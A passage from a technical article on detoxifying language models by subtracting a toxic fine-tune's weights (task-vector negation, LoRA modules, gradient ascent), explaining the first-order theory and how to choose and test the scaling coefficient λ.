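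PEFT has a similar function, `add_weighted_adapter`. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains that its `linear` option also works on B and A separately. The `cat` option places the matrices of the two modules side by side, which has the same effect as adding the two modules' weighted outputs. With weights of 1.4 and −0.4, this is exactly the merge formula. The resulting module is larger because the ranks add up, so two modules of rank 16, as in the Alpaca-LoRA experiment, become one of rank 32.

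PEFT's default, `svd`, also combines the products, but it reduces the result to the larger of the two original ranks unless the user sets a higher one. For two rank-16 modules, this may discard part of the edit. Hugging Face recommends trying `cat` first, which seems right for subtraction, although the advice comes from experiments that added skills together.

According to release notes on SourceForge, PEFT's `add_weighted_adapter` accepted only positive weights until version 0.18.0. To subtract a LoRA module with an earlier version, one has to flip the sign of its B matrix by hand or do the subtraction on the full weights.

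### Matching the starting point

The two models in a subtraction must share a starting point as well as an architecture. If someone trains the toxic copy from one release of a model and then subtracts the weights of a later release, the difference also contains everything the developer changed between the two releases. The subtraction will still run without an error because the matrices have the right shapes. Recording the exact starting checkpoint (the saved set of weights) before training helps avoid this mistake.

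Fine-tuning can also add weights, for example for new vocabulary entries. The base model has no matching weights to subtract from these. For new parts such as a classifier's output layer, Ilharco and colleagues suggest editing only the weights that both models share, though they didn't test this.

In LoRA, B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero before training and equals the whole change afterwards. A's random starting values affect training, but negating B still negates the change exactly.

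Some newer initialization methods break this rule. PiSSA moves the largest components of W into the module before training, so the module starts from B₀A₀ instead of zero and the frozen matrix keeps only the remainder. After training, the real change is BA − B₀A₀. Reversing the sign of B would subtract both the toxic change and those components, which the frozen matrix already lacks. The result is close to W − 2B₀A₀, which would probably ruin the model. OLoRA and CorDA cause a similar problem. PEFT can convert such modules into ordinary LoRA modules, but only if their initial values were saved before training.

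The random starting values of LoRA modules can also affect how well the modules combine. Zhang and colleagues compared merging modules that started from the same random A matrix with merging modules that started from different ones. They merged two modules trained on different parts of the same dataset and, in separate tests, combined three modules to transfer sentiment analysis between Amazon and Yelp reviews. Different starting values generally made the merged modules slightly worse. Neither set of tests involved toxicity, so the results are only indirect evidence about detoxification. The issue didn't arise for Alpaca-LoRA, because its toxic module was trained by continuing from the existing one.

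### Merging the edit or keeping it removable

A full-weight edit is always part of the model, but a negated LoRA module can either be merged into the weights by calculating W − λBA once, or kept as a separate file that the software applies each time the model runs. Both give the same output, apart from rounding.

Merging makes the model faster because a separate module adds calculations at every layer it affects. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA so that a merged module adds no delay. The delay from a separate module can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks (experts) for each token. When a module covers the experts' weights, PEFT may calculate the module's contribution for every expert, including those the model doesn't use for that token. PEFT's documentation recommends merging in this case.

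A separate module is more convenient while one is still choosing λ. Trying another value means rescaling B, and removing the edit means switching the module off. PEFT can also apply the module to only some prompts in a batch, so the edited and original models can answer the same prompts side by side. A separate module also preserves small changes better, because the software doesn't have to add them to W and round the result. The file is tiny for a small model such as GPT-2 Large, where a rank-8 module on the query and value matrices has about 1.5 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's weights.

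However, anyone who can switch the edit off can also reverse the sign of B again and recover the toxic module. A sensible compromise is to keep the module separate during testing and merge it before release. In PEFT, `merge_and_unload` returns a standalone model without a separate module, while `merge_adapter` lets users undo the merge later. Merging prevents people from accidentally running the model without the edit, but it doesn't keep the toxic change secret.

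### The procedure in pseudocode

Below, `lam` is λ, `s` is the fixed LoRA factor, and `@` is matrix multiplication. The LoRA lines assume ordinary modules with the default initialization.

```
# Full weights
for each distinct weight matrix:
    tau   = W_toxic - W_base
    W_new = W_base - lam * tau

# A fresh LoRA module
for each adapted matrix:
    W_new = W - lam * s * (B @ A)

# A toxic module trained from an existing one (B1, A1)
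for each adapted matrix:
    W_new = W + (1 + lam) * s * (B1 @ A1) - lam * s * (Bt @ At)

# (IA)3
for each learned scale l:
    l_new = 1 - lam * (l - 1)
```

Each new value of λ should start from the original weights, not from the last edited model, or the subtractions will accumulate.

A few quick checks catch most mistakes. Apart from rounding, λ = 0 should give back the original model and λ = −1 the toxic copy. The formula 2 − λl fails at λ = 0 because it doubles every activation. Combining B and A separately passes both checks, however, because its error contains the factor λ(1 + λ), which is zero at both values. Doubling λ reveals this mistake, since the difference from the original weights should also double. In the single-number example, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 should increase the difference from 0.4 to 0.8, but combining the matrices separately gives 0.28 and 0.52.

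## Why moving away from a toxic copy lowers toxicity

Training on toxic text changes a model's weights in a way that makes such text more likely. Calculus shows why a small step in the opposite direction should make it less likely. A larger step may not, because a language model's output depends on its weights in a very nonlinear way. Experiments, many of them on image models, give some idea of how large the step can be.

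### The first-order argument

Let log p(x) be the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to a text x. Its gradient, ∇log p(x), is a list with one number per weight: the rate at which log p(x) rises as that weight increases. To estimate the effect of a small weight change, one multiplies each weight's change by its number in the gradient and adds up the results. This sum is a dot product. Negation changes the weights by −λτ, so for small λ:

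log p(x; θ − λτ) ≈ log p(x; θ) − λτ·∇log p(x; θ)

Subtracting the toxic vector makes a text less likely if the text's gradient points in a similar direction to the vector. Suppose a model has only two weights and the toxic vector is (0.03, −0.01). If an insult has the gradient (40, −20), its dot product with the toxic vector is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. With λ = 0.5, the insult's log-probability falls by 0.7, which halves its probability. A recipe with the gradient (5, 15) has a dot product of 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, so its probability stays the same.

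Small effects add up over a text because its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each token's log-probability falls by only 0.05, a 20-token insult becomes about 63% less likely.

The toxic vector lines up with the gradients of toxic text because fine-tuning builds it out of them. A plain training step adds a small multiple of the gradient of some toxic comments to the weights. If these gradients don't change much during training, the toxic vector is roughly their sum, and τ·∇log p(x) measures how similar the gradient of x is to those of the training comments. Negation can therefore suppress an insult that is not in the corpus, as long as the insult depends on the weights in a similar way. (In practice, optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, so the sum is only approximate.)

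Probabilities add up to one, so making toxic texts less likely must make other texts more likely, but the formula doesn't ensure that these are sensible. A small step away from toxicity should still do little damage overall, because training leaves a base model near a point where small weight changes hardly affect its average log-probability on its training corpus. Near that point, the damage should grow roughly with λ², while the reduction in toxicity grows with λ. This is only a heuristic, since developers stop training before the model reaches an exact optimum.

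### The link to anti-expert decoding

Anti-expert decoding, which compares the base model with a toxic copy during generation, turns out to be nearly the same operation. The toxic copy has the weights θ + τ, so the same approximation gives log p_toxic(x) ≈ log p_base(x) + τ·∇log p_base(x). Rearranging gives the relation that Lu and colleagues derive for UniDetox, their method of detoxifying models with generated text:

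log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ·∇log p_base(x)

(The last line of the derivation in their appendix has the sign reversed, but the equation in the main text is correct.) The right-hand side, multiplied by λ, is the change that negation makes. Substituting it into the formula for the edited model gives:

log p_new(x) ≈ (1 + λ) log p_base(x) − λ log p_toxic(x)

This is the anti-expert rule with λ as its strength. To first order, subtracting weights and subtracting log-probabilities have the same effect.

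In UniDetox, Lu and colleagues generate text to which GPT-2 XL assigns a much higher probability than its toxic copy does, and then fine-tune on it. The gradients of such text tend to point away from the toxic vector, so training on it moves the weights in a similar direction to subtracting that vector.

The relation also covers decoding with a non-toxic expert. In the version that *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests on GPT-2, the rule is:

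log p_new = log p_base + α(log p_expert − log p_anti) + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The matching weight edit would be θ + α(θ_expert − θ_anti), which moves θ in the direction from the toxic copy's weights to those of a copy trained on non-toxic comments.

Ilharco and colleagues compared averaging the weights of two fine-tuned image models with averaging their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99, with averaging outputs slightly more accurate. But an average lies between the two trained models, and negation moves beyond them, where there is less evidence that combining weights approximates combining outputs. Negation and anti-experts are clearly not interchangeable at the strengths people use. In Lu and colleagues' tests, negation worked better than an anti-expert on OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and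 worse on LLaMA-2-7B.

### Where the approximation fails

The first-order formula treats the model as linear in its weights. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* using CLIP, the image model from the earlier negation experiments. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original weights and applied ordinary task vectors to it. On single tasks, the linear version was much less accurate than the fine-tuned model. The weight change was therefore too large, or the model's output too curved in that region, for the approximation to capture the full effect of fine-tuning.

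Subtracting a task vector removed unwanted abilities more effectively in the linear approximation than in the ordinary model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP models while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on ImageNet, their control task. In the smallest model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 48.4% to 24.0% with the ordinary version and to 14.8% with the linear one. Fine-tuning the linear version from the start lowered it to 10.9%. At least in these classifiers, the nonlinear part of the model's response seems to hinder negation rather than explain its success. However, a linearized network is not an ordinary model with edited weights, and it takes more compute to train and run.

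Even a small λ can be too large for a language model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, setting λ to 0.14 raised the perplexity of generated text, calculated with LLaMA-2-7B, from 10.69 to 275.51 for Falcon-7B, but only from 17.30 to 25.81 for OPT-6.7B. Whether λ is too large depends on how λτ compares with the curvature of the particular model, so it can't be judged from λ alone.

Curvature can also help. Suppose the loss on toxic text, which is the average of −log p(x), is convex (bowl-shaped) along the line through the toxic copy and the base model. Then moving beyond the base model by λ raises the loss by at least λ times the amount by which toxic training lowered it. If training lowered the loss by 0.4, negation with λ = 0.5 would raise it by at least 0.2. But the loss on ordinary text may also curve upwards along this line, and nobody has proved that a real language model's loss is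 convex along it.

### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

Gradient ascent is also meant to make toxic text less likely, by reversing each training step. For a single plain step, it gives the same weights as negation. A training step of size η on toxic text x moves the weights from θ to θ + η∇log p(x), so the toxic vector is η∇log p(x). Subtracting the whole vector from θ gives θ − η∇log p(x), which is also the result of one step of gradient ascent.

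The methods diverge because later steps depend on the weights reached so far. In a model's output layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Ordinary training raises p, so the gradient shrinks from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, as the log-probability approaches its maximum of zero. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows to 0.99 when p is 0.01 and stays near 1 as the log-probability keeps falling, since it has no lower bound.

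Ilharco and colleagues ran gradient ascent on GPT-2 with the same settings as their toxic fine-tuning. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets:

| Edit | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% (25.2) | 4.3% (18.5) | 4.8% (16.4) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% (over 10¹⁰) | 0.0% (over 10¹⁰) | 0.0% (over 10¹⁰) |
| Random vector | 3.2% (25.3) | 4.2% (18.5) | 4.8% (16.4) |
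| Negated toxic vector | 2.5% (25.3) | 1.8% (18.9) | 0.8% (16.9) |

A perplexity above 10¹⁰ means the models had lost all ability to predict text. After gradient ascent, the average toxicity score of GPT-2 Large's outputs was 0.45, although none of them counted as toxic. The classifier was probably never trained on text like this, so its scores meant little.

Negation avoids this runaway because the toxic copy's training has already ended, so the toxic vector has a fixed length. With λ of at most 1, the edited weights are no further from the base model than the toxic copy is. The model can still lose ability within that limit, as Falcon-7B's perplexity at λ = 0.14 shows.

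Researchers have also tried to make gradient ascent more stable. In their survey of unlearning, Lizzo and Heck describe gradient ascent as notoriously unstable at scale and discuss alternatives such as negative preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer the unwanted responses less. With this method, the model collapses much more slowly than with gradient ascent.

A simpler remedy is to move only part of the way towards a gradient-ascent copy. The edited weights are θ + β(θ_asc − θ), where θ_asc is the weights after gradient ascent and β is between 0 and 1. In Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments, this gave a better trade-off than negation between forgetting the unwanted task and keeping accuracy on ImageNet. This is surprising because full gradient ascent cut the largest model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 16.3%. Perhaps the direction towards a ruined model is still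 useful because gradient ascent finds the changes that lower performance directly, while negation infers them from changes that raise it. Ilharco and colleagues tested this only on image classifiers, so it is unclear whether it would beat negation at detoxifying GPT-2.

### The random-vector control

Any large enough disturbance might make a model less toxic, simply by making it worse at everything. To test this, Ilharco and colleagues replaced the toxic vector with random numbers of the same overall size. For each layer, they drew every entry from a normal distribution and then rescaled the result to the length of the toxic vector in that layer:

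τ_scaled = τ_rand × ‖τ‖ / ‖τ_rand‖

Matching the random vector's length to the toxic vector's in each layer matters because fine-tuning may change some layers much more than others. In GPT-2 Large, the random vector left the toxic generation rate unchanged at 4.8% and perplexity unchanged at 16.4. The effect of subtracting the toxic fine-tune therefore depends on the direction of the weight change, not only on its size.

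We would expect this from the first-order argument. In a space with 774 million dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given gradient is typically around 0.00004, so their dot product is close to zero for both toxic and ordinary text.

The control is less convincing for GPT-2 Small, where 3.2% of outputs were toxic with the random vector and 2.5% after negation. With a thousand outputs per model, chance could easily produce that gap.

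Random numbers are also a fairly weak control, because they lack the structure of a vector from real training. Subtracting the toxic vector might work by moving the model away from online comments in general. As evidence against this, toxic outputs also fell, to 1.8%, when Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on non-toxic comments from the same collection, which presumably moved the model towards the style of online comments rather than away from it, as subtraction presumably does. A stricter test would be to subtract the vector from the non-toxic comments. If toxicity still fell, part of the effect would be unrelated to toxic content.

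### When subtraction leaves other abilities intact

By the first-order formula, negation doesn't change a text's probability if τ·∇log p(x) = 0, that is, if the toxic vector is orthogonal to the text's gradient. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, for a linearized model, this condition is equivalent to one task vector not interfering with another task. The next question is when real task vectors satisfy it.

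Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, with the largest overlaps between related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. They suggest that this is why adding vectors causes so little interference. The explanation is plausible, but near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence for it, since almost any two random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

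Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the desired property by what the model does. A model has weight disentanglement if each task vector changes its output only on that task's inputs. For a single toxic vector, this means:

f(x; θ − λτ) = f(x; θ) for every input x outside the toxic task

Here f is the model's output. The definition doesn't require the model to be linear. To measure how far CLIP is from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding a second task vector changed predictions on the first vector's task. These changes were rare near the original weights and became more common once the coefficients of both vectors exceeded 1. They conclude that this is why the best coefficients are usually below 1.

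Disentanglement also seems to come from pre-training. Among networks fine-tuned without pre-training, the smallest averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks. Adding its task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as no training. So task arithmetic doesn't work on every network, which fits the idea that pre-training sorts different skills into partly separate directions.

Liu, Yin and colleagues propose a mechanism for this sorting. If two tasks rely on entirely different internal features of a linearized model, their vectors can't interfere. The researchers acknowledge that in practice, different tasks usually share features. Toxic and harmless writing share vocabulary and grammar, so we should expect some interference.

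*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guarantee. It analyses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, without linearizing it, but only in a very simple setting with one layer, one attention head and yes-or-no tasks. Each task is to decide whether tokens with a certain pattern outnumber tokens with the opposite pattern. The dot product α of two tasks' patterns is zero if the tasks are irrelevant to each other, positive if they are aligned (learning one helps with the other) and negative if they are contradictory.

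Li and colleagues take a model that includes the vector for a wanted task and subtract the vector for an unwanted one. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other, the model fails at the unwanted task and keeps the wanted one, with an error bound that grows with the amount subtracted. Subtraction also works for contradictory tasks, up to a limit that depends on α. For aligned tasks, the theorem covers only coefficients of zero or more, so it gives no guarantee for subtraction.

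An experiment with coloured digits tested these cases. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the colours gave helpful or misleading hints. For irrelevant tasks, the best subtraction lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 50%, the same as guessing, and lowered accuracy on the wanted task by about half a percentage point. For aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing.

The theorem is less reassuring for detoxification than it sounds, because its starting network is untrained and so never had the unwanted skill, whereas a base model already writes toxic text before anyone edits it. For irrelevant tasks, the theorem's conditions hold even when λ is zero.

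A further experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They trained Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector trained on the first Harry Potter book alone. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA module, the falls were 36%, 24% and 14%. Subtraction also affected text it didn't target, and the effect was larger for similar text.

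A real language model doesn't meet the assumptions behind these results. It has many layers, its tasks share features, and the weight changes may be too large for a linear approximation. The assumption that each task has separate inputs also fits toxicity poorly, because a harmless prompt can lead to either a polite or an abusive continuation, and negation should make the abusive one less likely. If "toxic inputs" meant only toxic prompts, a perfectly disentangled edit would leave the output for harmless prompts unchanged, which would defeat much of its purpose.

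Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, studied a closer analogue: image classifiers trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted data, much as a base model is trained on a mixture of harmless and toxic text. They fine-tuned each classifier on more corrupted examples and subtracted the resulting change. This nearly eliminated hidden triggers that forced a particular answer, and it recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. They describe the corruption's direction as mostly distinct from that of the clean data. The same is probably true of toxicity, and the overlap is one reason an edit can damage useful abilities.

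### Less likely is not erased

The first-order argument shows that negation lowers the probability of toxic text, but not that it removes information about insults or stereotypes from the model. If 0.8% of outputs are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 independent outputs is still about 18%, compared with 71% at the original rate of 4.8%.

Ilharco and colleagues describe negation as "forgetting", but a low score can have other causes. In the coloured-digit experiment, when the tasks contradicted each other, subtraction left the model with only 5% accuracy on the unwanted task. Reversing every answer would give 95%, so the model had not forgotten the task. A language model may likewise stop producing an insult but still represent its meaning.

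Anti-expert decoding can't erase anything, because it leaves every weight of the base model unchanged, yet to first order it changes the output in the same way as negation. Low toxicity in the output therefore can't show whether negation has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Better tests would be whether the edited model can still recognize abuse, or how quickly a little toxic fine-tuning brings the behaviour back. Lizzo and Heck list guarantees of forgetting among the open problems for methods that edit weights.

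Suppression is often enough to make a model more polite, and it may be better than erasing what the model knows about toxic language, since a model that moderates comments or answers questions about harassment needs to know what an insult is. Suppression is much weaker protection when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge or private data, because it only makes the information less likely to appear, and someone may still be able to extract it.

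## Choosing how much to subtract

The main setting left to choose after computing the toxic vector is the scaling coefficient λ. It has to be large enough to reduce toxicity but small enough that the model can still write sensible text. Trying a value takes only a subtraction and a round of tests, so researchers usually try several and keep the largest one that does acceptably little damage. Published experiments have used values from 0.14 to 2, none of which is a safe default for a new model.

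### The standard rule

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ for GPT-2 in four steps:

1. Measure the original model's perplexity on WikiText-103.
2. Make edited models with λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Measure the perplexity of each edited model on the same text.
4. Keep the largest λ whose perplexity is within 0.5 of the original.

For GPT-2 Large, which has a perplexity of 16.4, the limit is about 16.9. The choice of λ doesn't depend on toxicity. This is based on the assumption that subtracting more of the vector always removes more toxicity, so only the damage needs a limit. The assumption is reasonable for small λ, where the first-order argument supports it, but less certain for larger λ.

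The rule is useful only if the unwanted behaviour declines before everything else does. Ilharco and colleagues checked this on image models by plotting accuracy on the unwanted task against accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, as λ increased. Subtracting a real task vector lowered accuracy on the unwanted task faster at first, so some values of λ gave a model that was bad at that task but still good at ImageNet. With a random vector of the same length, the two accuracies fell together at all values of λ.

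For these image models, the researchers tried λ in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest value that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The largest CLIP model started at 75.5%, so its accuracy had to stay above about 71.7%.

The image rule sets a relative limit, but the text rule lets perplexity rise by a fixed 0.5, so it gets looser as models get better at predicting text. That rise is 2% of GPT-2 Small's perplexity and 3% of GPT-2 Large's. It would be 9.5% for Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model whose perplexity Gao and colleagues measured at 5.265. A 3% limit would be as strict as the text rule was for GPT-2 Large, and would let Alpaca-7B's perplexity rise by only 0.16.

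### Where the limit fell for GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied the text rule to three toxic copies of GPT-2 Large, which had an original perplexity of 16.44 and therefore a limit of 16.94:

| Toxic copy | Chosen λ | Perplexity after negation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 16.94 | 0.50 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 16.67 | 0.23 |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 | 16.92 | 0.48 |

For LoRA, the list of values ran out before the budget did.

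λ can be set above 1 as easily as below it. If damage grows with λ², the LoRA edit would reach the limit at about λ = 1.5. In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues used λ = 2 to subtract vectors trained on stereotyped sentences from GPT-2's weights. When the largest value tried passes the test, it makes sense to try larger ones, although only one in a thousand of the LoRA edit's outputs was still toxic, so there was little left to gain.

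In other experiments, too, the search may have stopped at λ = 1 before reaching the limit. When Ilharco and colleagues made the largest CLIP model forget handwritten digits, its ImageNet accuracy was still 74.9%, well above the limit of 71.7%. Their edit of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity only from 25.2 to 25.3, about a fifth of the allowed increase. Their tables don't list the chosen λ, so it is also possible that the next step overshot the limit. Either way, the edit damaged GPT-2 Small much less than GPT-2 Large, so comparing the two sizes is slightly unfair.

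For Alpaca-LoRA, Zhang and colleagues tried the same values of λ and used 0.4. They report helpfulness ratings but not perplexity for that model, so they may have chosen 0.4 based on a different trade-off. They list having to tune λ as a limitation of their method and hope future work will calculate it automatically.

The search rule limits the rise in perplexity to 0.5, so a small rise isn't evidence that the method does little harm to the model. Even a terrible vector would satisfy the rule at λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted. How much toxicity has fallen when perplexity reaches the limit is more informative.

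### An overshoot in OPT-1.3B

Gao and colleagues show what can happen without such a limit. They trained toxic LoRA modules for three of Meta's OPT models on Civil Comments and subtracted each one with λ = 0.6. They used Ilharco and colleagues' provocative prompt and the same WikiText-103 test:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 24.5% → 7.5% | 23.703 → 25.730 | 2.03 |
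| OPT-350M | 18.5% → 4.0% | 18.562 → 20.257 | 1.70 |
| OPT-1.3B | 15.5% → 1.0% | 12.516 → 16.649 | 4.13 |

Editing OPT-1.3B raised its perplexity by a third, to more than 3.6 above the limit of 13.016 that the standard rule would have set. The result looks excellent only on toxicity. The two smaller models also exceeded their limits, though by less.

Gao and colleagues then varied λ from 0.3 to 0.8 on OPT-1.3B. Toxicity was low across much of this range, but perplexity surged once λ exceeded 0.5 and was already rising steeply at 0.6.

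They chose a common λ to compare plain negation with their own filtered version, which barely changed perplexity. Although both methods subtract with the same coefficient, the comparison is partly unfair because anyone using plain negation would have tuned λ and stopped earlier, which would have done less damage and probably left more toxicity. It would be more useful to know how toxic the plainly negated model is at a perplexity of 13.016.

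The λ that would reach this limit is hard to estimate from the published numbers. If damage were proportional to λ², a rise of 4.13 at λ = 0.6 would imply a rise of 0.5 at about λ = 0.21. The surge above λ = 0.5 suggests that damage grows faster than that in this model. If so, less of the damage occurs at small λ, and the limit is reached somewhat above 0.21.

Gao and colleagues' experiments on memorized text allow a rough check of the λ² rule. They fine-tuned two GPT-Neo models on passages from the models' own training data, then subtracted the result to make the models forget those passages. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the rise in perplexity from 0.15 to 0.51 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 0.81 to 3.71 in the 125-million-parameter one. The damage therefore grew by factors of 3.4 and 4.6, compared with the factor of 4 that the rule predicts. The rule seems good enough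 for choosing which values to try next, but the OPT-1.3B results show that relying on it without measuring the damage is risky.

### Why λ doesn't carry over between experiments

The edit subtracts λτ, where τ is the toxic vector, so λ has meaning only relative to the length of τ. Doubling τ and halving λ gives exactly the same model. Several training choices affect the length of τ, and papers differ in all of them.

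The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate at every step. Zhang and colleagues' full fine-tuning took about 5,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so no weight could move much more than 0.05. Lu and colleagues used the same learning rate for their toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, but their small batches led to nearly 19,000 steps, so their weights could move almost four times as far. Most weights move much less than these limits because successive steps partly cancel out.

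For a LoRA module, the rank and the fixed scaling factor matter too. Gao and colleagues set both the rank and lora_alpha to 16, which makes the factor 1. With lora_alpha at 32, the same B and A matrices would represent a change twice as large, and λ = 0.3 would do what 0.6 did. (Training with a different lora_alpha would also lead to different matrices, so one can't simply convert the value of λ from one setting to another.)

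The published results give little reason to think that λ can be predicted from these settings. Gao and colleagues trained the OPT-1.3B module for 96 steps, while Zhang and colleagues trained their GPT-2 Large module at the same learning rate for about 3,400. Subtracting all of the longer run's vector raised perplexity by 0.23, while subtracting 60% of the shorter run's vector raised it by 4.13. One would expect the reverse, because more training should produce a larger vector that does more damage when subtracted. The models, ranks and batch sizes differ, and perhaps the scaling factors do as well.

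The direction of the vector matters as much as its length. The GPT-Neo modules were trained for 2,350 steps with the same learning rate and rank as the OPT ones, and subtracting the whole module from the larger GPT-Neo worsened its score by only 0.51. Fine-tuning on text that a model has already seen in training probably changes the weights less, and less disruptively, than fine-tuning on abusive comments.

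Some evidence suggests that λ can compensate for the length of training. In Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments, the task vector turned towards its final direction early on, and adding a vector saved after a few hundred steps worked about as well as adding the finished one. If toxic vectors behave the same way, further training mostly makes the vector longer, and a smaller λ undoes this. Rescaling wouldn't necessarily correct for a high learning rate, which hurt models with added task vectors more than it hurt the individual fine-tuned models. The vector itself had become less suitable for arithmetic.

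Ilharco and colleagues found that coefficients from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best for adding vectors together, but the best value varied widely between experiments, and they recommend tuning it each time. That range is a poor default for subtraction because it comes from a different operation and would be far too high for some models.

A more portable description of an edit would give the length of λτ relative to that of the original weights, along with the rise in perplexity. Neither number depends on how someone divides the edit between λ and τ.

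### Different models need different values

The clearest evidence that λ depends on the model comes from Lu and colleagues' tests of plain negation on 7-billion-parameter models. The λ of 0.14 that multiplied Falcon-7B's perplexity by almost 26 raised OPT-6.7B's by only about half, and it took LLaMA-2-7B's from 8.56 to 72.77. (This is perplexity on generated text, so it doesn't compare directly with the WikiText-103 figures.)

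The standard list of values is too coarse for such models. If λ = 0.1 already breaks the limit, the rule returns λ = 0, which leaves the model unedited. A better search would start with something like 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, continue upwards until a value fails, and then try a few values between the last success and the first failure.

Lu and colleagues used a different rule to tune λ separately for each model. Among the values that kept perplexity under a ceiling, they picked the one with the least toxicity on 896 validation prompts from ToxiGen. They then reported results on 940 other prompts. Choosing the lowest toxicity is safer than choosing the largest λ because it still works if toxicity stops falling as λ increases.

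The UniDetox paper's perplexity ceiling is harder to defend as a standard of acceptable damage. The paper set it 10% above the highest perplexity that its own method, UniDetox, had reached, to compare methods at similar fluency. On Falcon-7B, UniDetox had nearly tripled perplexity, from 10.69 to 31.61, so the rule accepted a negated model with a perplexity of 32.71. On LLaMA-2-7B, the paper kept a negated model with a perplexity of 9.39, which was no less toxic than the original on the main test groups. The negated OPT-6.7B model has a perplexity of 25.89, above the 18.2 that the rule would allow based on UniDetox's results for that model, so the paper may have used one ceiling for all models.

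Anti-expert decoding has a similar problem, since a strength of 1.8 raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 69.27 but OPT-6.7B's only to 25.92. UniDetox has no λ because it fine-tunes each model on detoxifying text, and Lu and colleagues chose its settings on GPT-2 XL and reused them for the other models. Their Falcon-7B results suggest that this doesn't fully remove the problem. One of their two learning rates tripled the model's perplexity, and the other lowered it.

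### What a perplexity budget misses

Perplexity is averaged over a whole corpus, so a small change in it can hide a large change in a small part of the corpus. When perplexity rises from 16.44 to 16.94, the average log-probability per token falls by 0.03. This could mean that every token became 3% less likely, which nobody would notice, or that 99% of tokens stayed the same and 1% became 20 times less likely. If that 1% consisted of words for religions or ethnic groups, which are common in abusive comments, the model might have become noticeably worse at discussing them while staying within the perplexity budget.

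One can check for this with little compute by measuring perplexity separately on several kinds of text, including harmless text about the groups that the toxic corpus attacks. A limit on the worst result would be stricter than a limit on the average.

Measuring the perplexity of generated text, as Lu and colleagues did, has another weakness, because dull and repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. After fine-tuning with the higher of their two learning rates, OPT-6.7B's perplexity fell from 17.30 to 10.62, and the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to text length fell too, from 0.44 to 0.30. A λ search that used only this kind of perplexity could select a model that repeats itself.

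### Testing the chosen λ on new prompts

Choosing λ by its toxicity score and then reporting the same score makes the edit look better than it is. Suppose five values of λ all give a true toxic generation rate of 2%, and each model generates 200 texts. On average, a model will produce four toxic texts, but the best of the five will typically produce only two. Reporting that model's 1% would understate the true rate by half.

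A separate set of prompts for the final test, like Lu and colleagues' 940, solves this. The original rule is less exposed to the problem because it chooses λ by perplexity alone. With that rule, the final perplexity should be measured on a text that wasn't used to choose λ. Zhang and colleagues, for example, didn't do this, and instead chose λ and reported the damage on the same WikiText-103 test.

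Small samples make measured toxicity rates imprecise, even without any selection. Gao and colleagues sampled 200 texts per model, so when OPT-1.3B's rate fell from 15.5% to 1.0%, the number of toxic texts fell from 31 to 2. A 95% confidence interval for the 1.0% rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The improvement is real, but a test this small can't distinguish between two values of λ that both work well.

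The new prompts should also be of a different kind. Most of the searches above used a single opening phrase about not caring whether something is controversial. Ilharco and colleagues also varied λ on RealToxicityPrompts, where toxicity fell as λ rose and GPT-2 Large's perplexity changed little. But a lot of toxicity remained on the 1,200 most difficult of its prompts. A λ that seems sufficient for one mildly provocative phrase may be too small when users are trying to elicit toxic text.

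It can be better to compare two toxic vectors at the same level of toxicity and see which does less damage to the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use this approach for a method that cleans up a finished weight edit. They rescale the cleaned edit until the model forgets roughly as much as it did with the original edit, using a separate sample of the material to be forgotten, and then check which model has kept more of its other abilities. They tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and on two other unlearning benchmarks, but not on toxicity. For detoxification, one would choose an acceptable toxic generation rate, find the λ at which each vector reaches it, and pick the vector that gives lower perplexity and better control-task scores.

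### Combining several toxic copies

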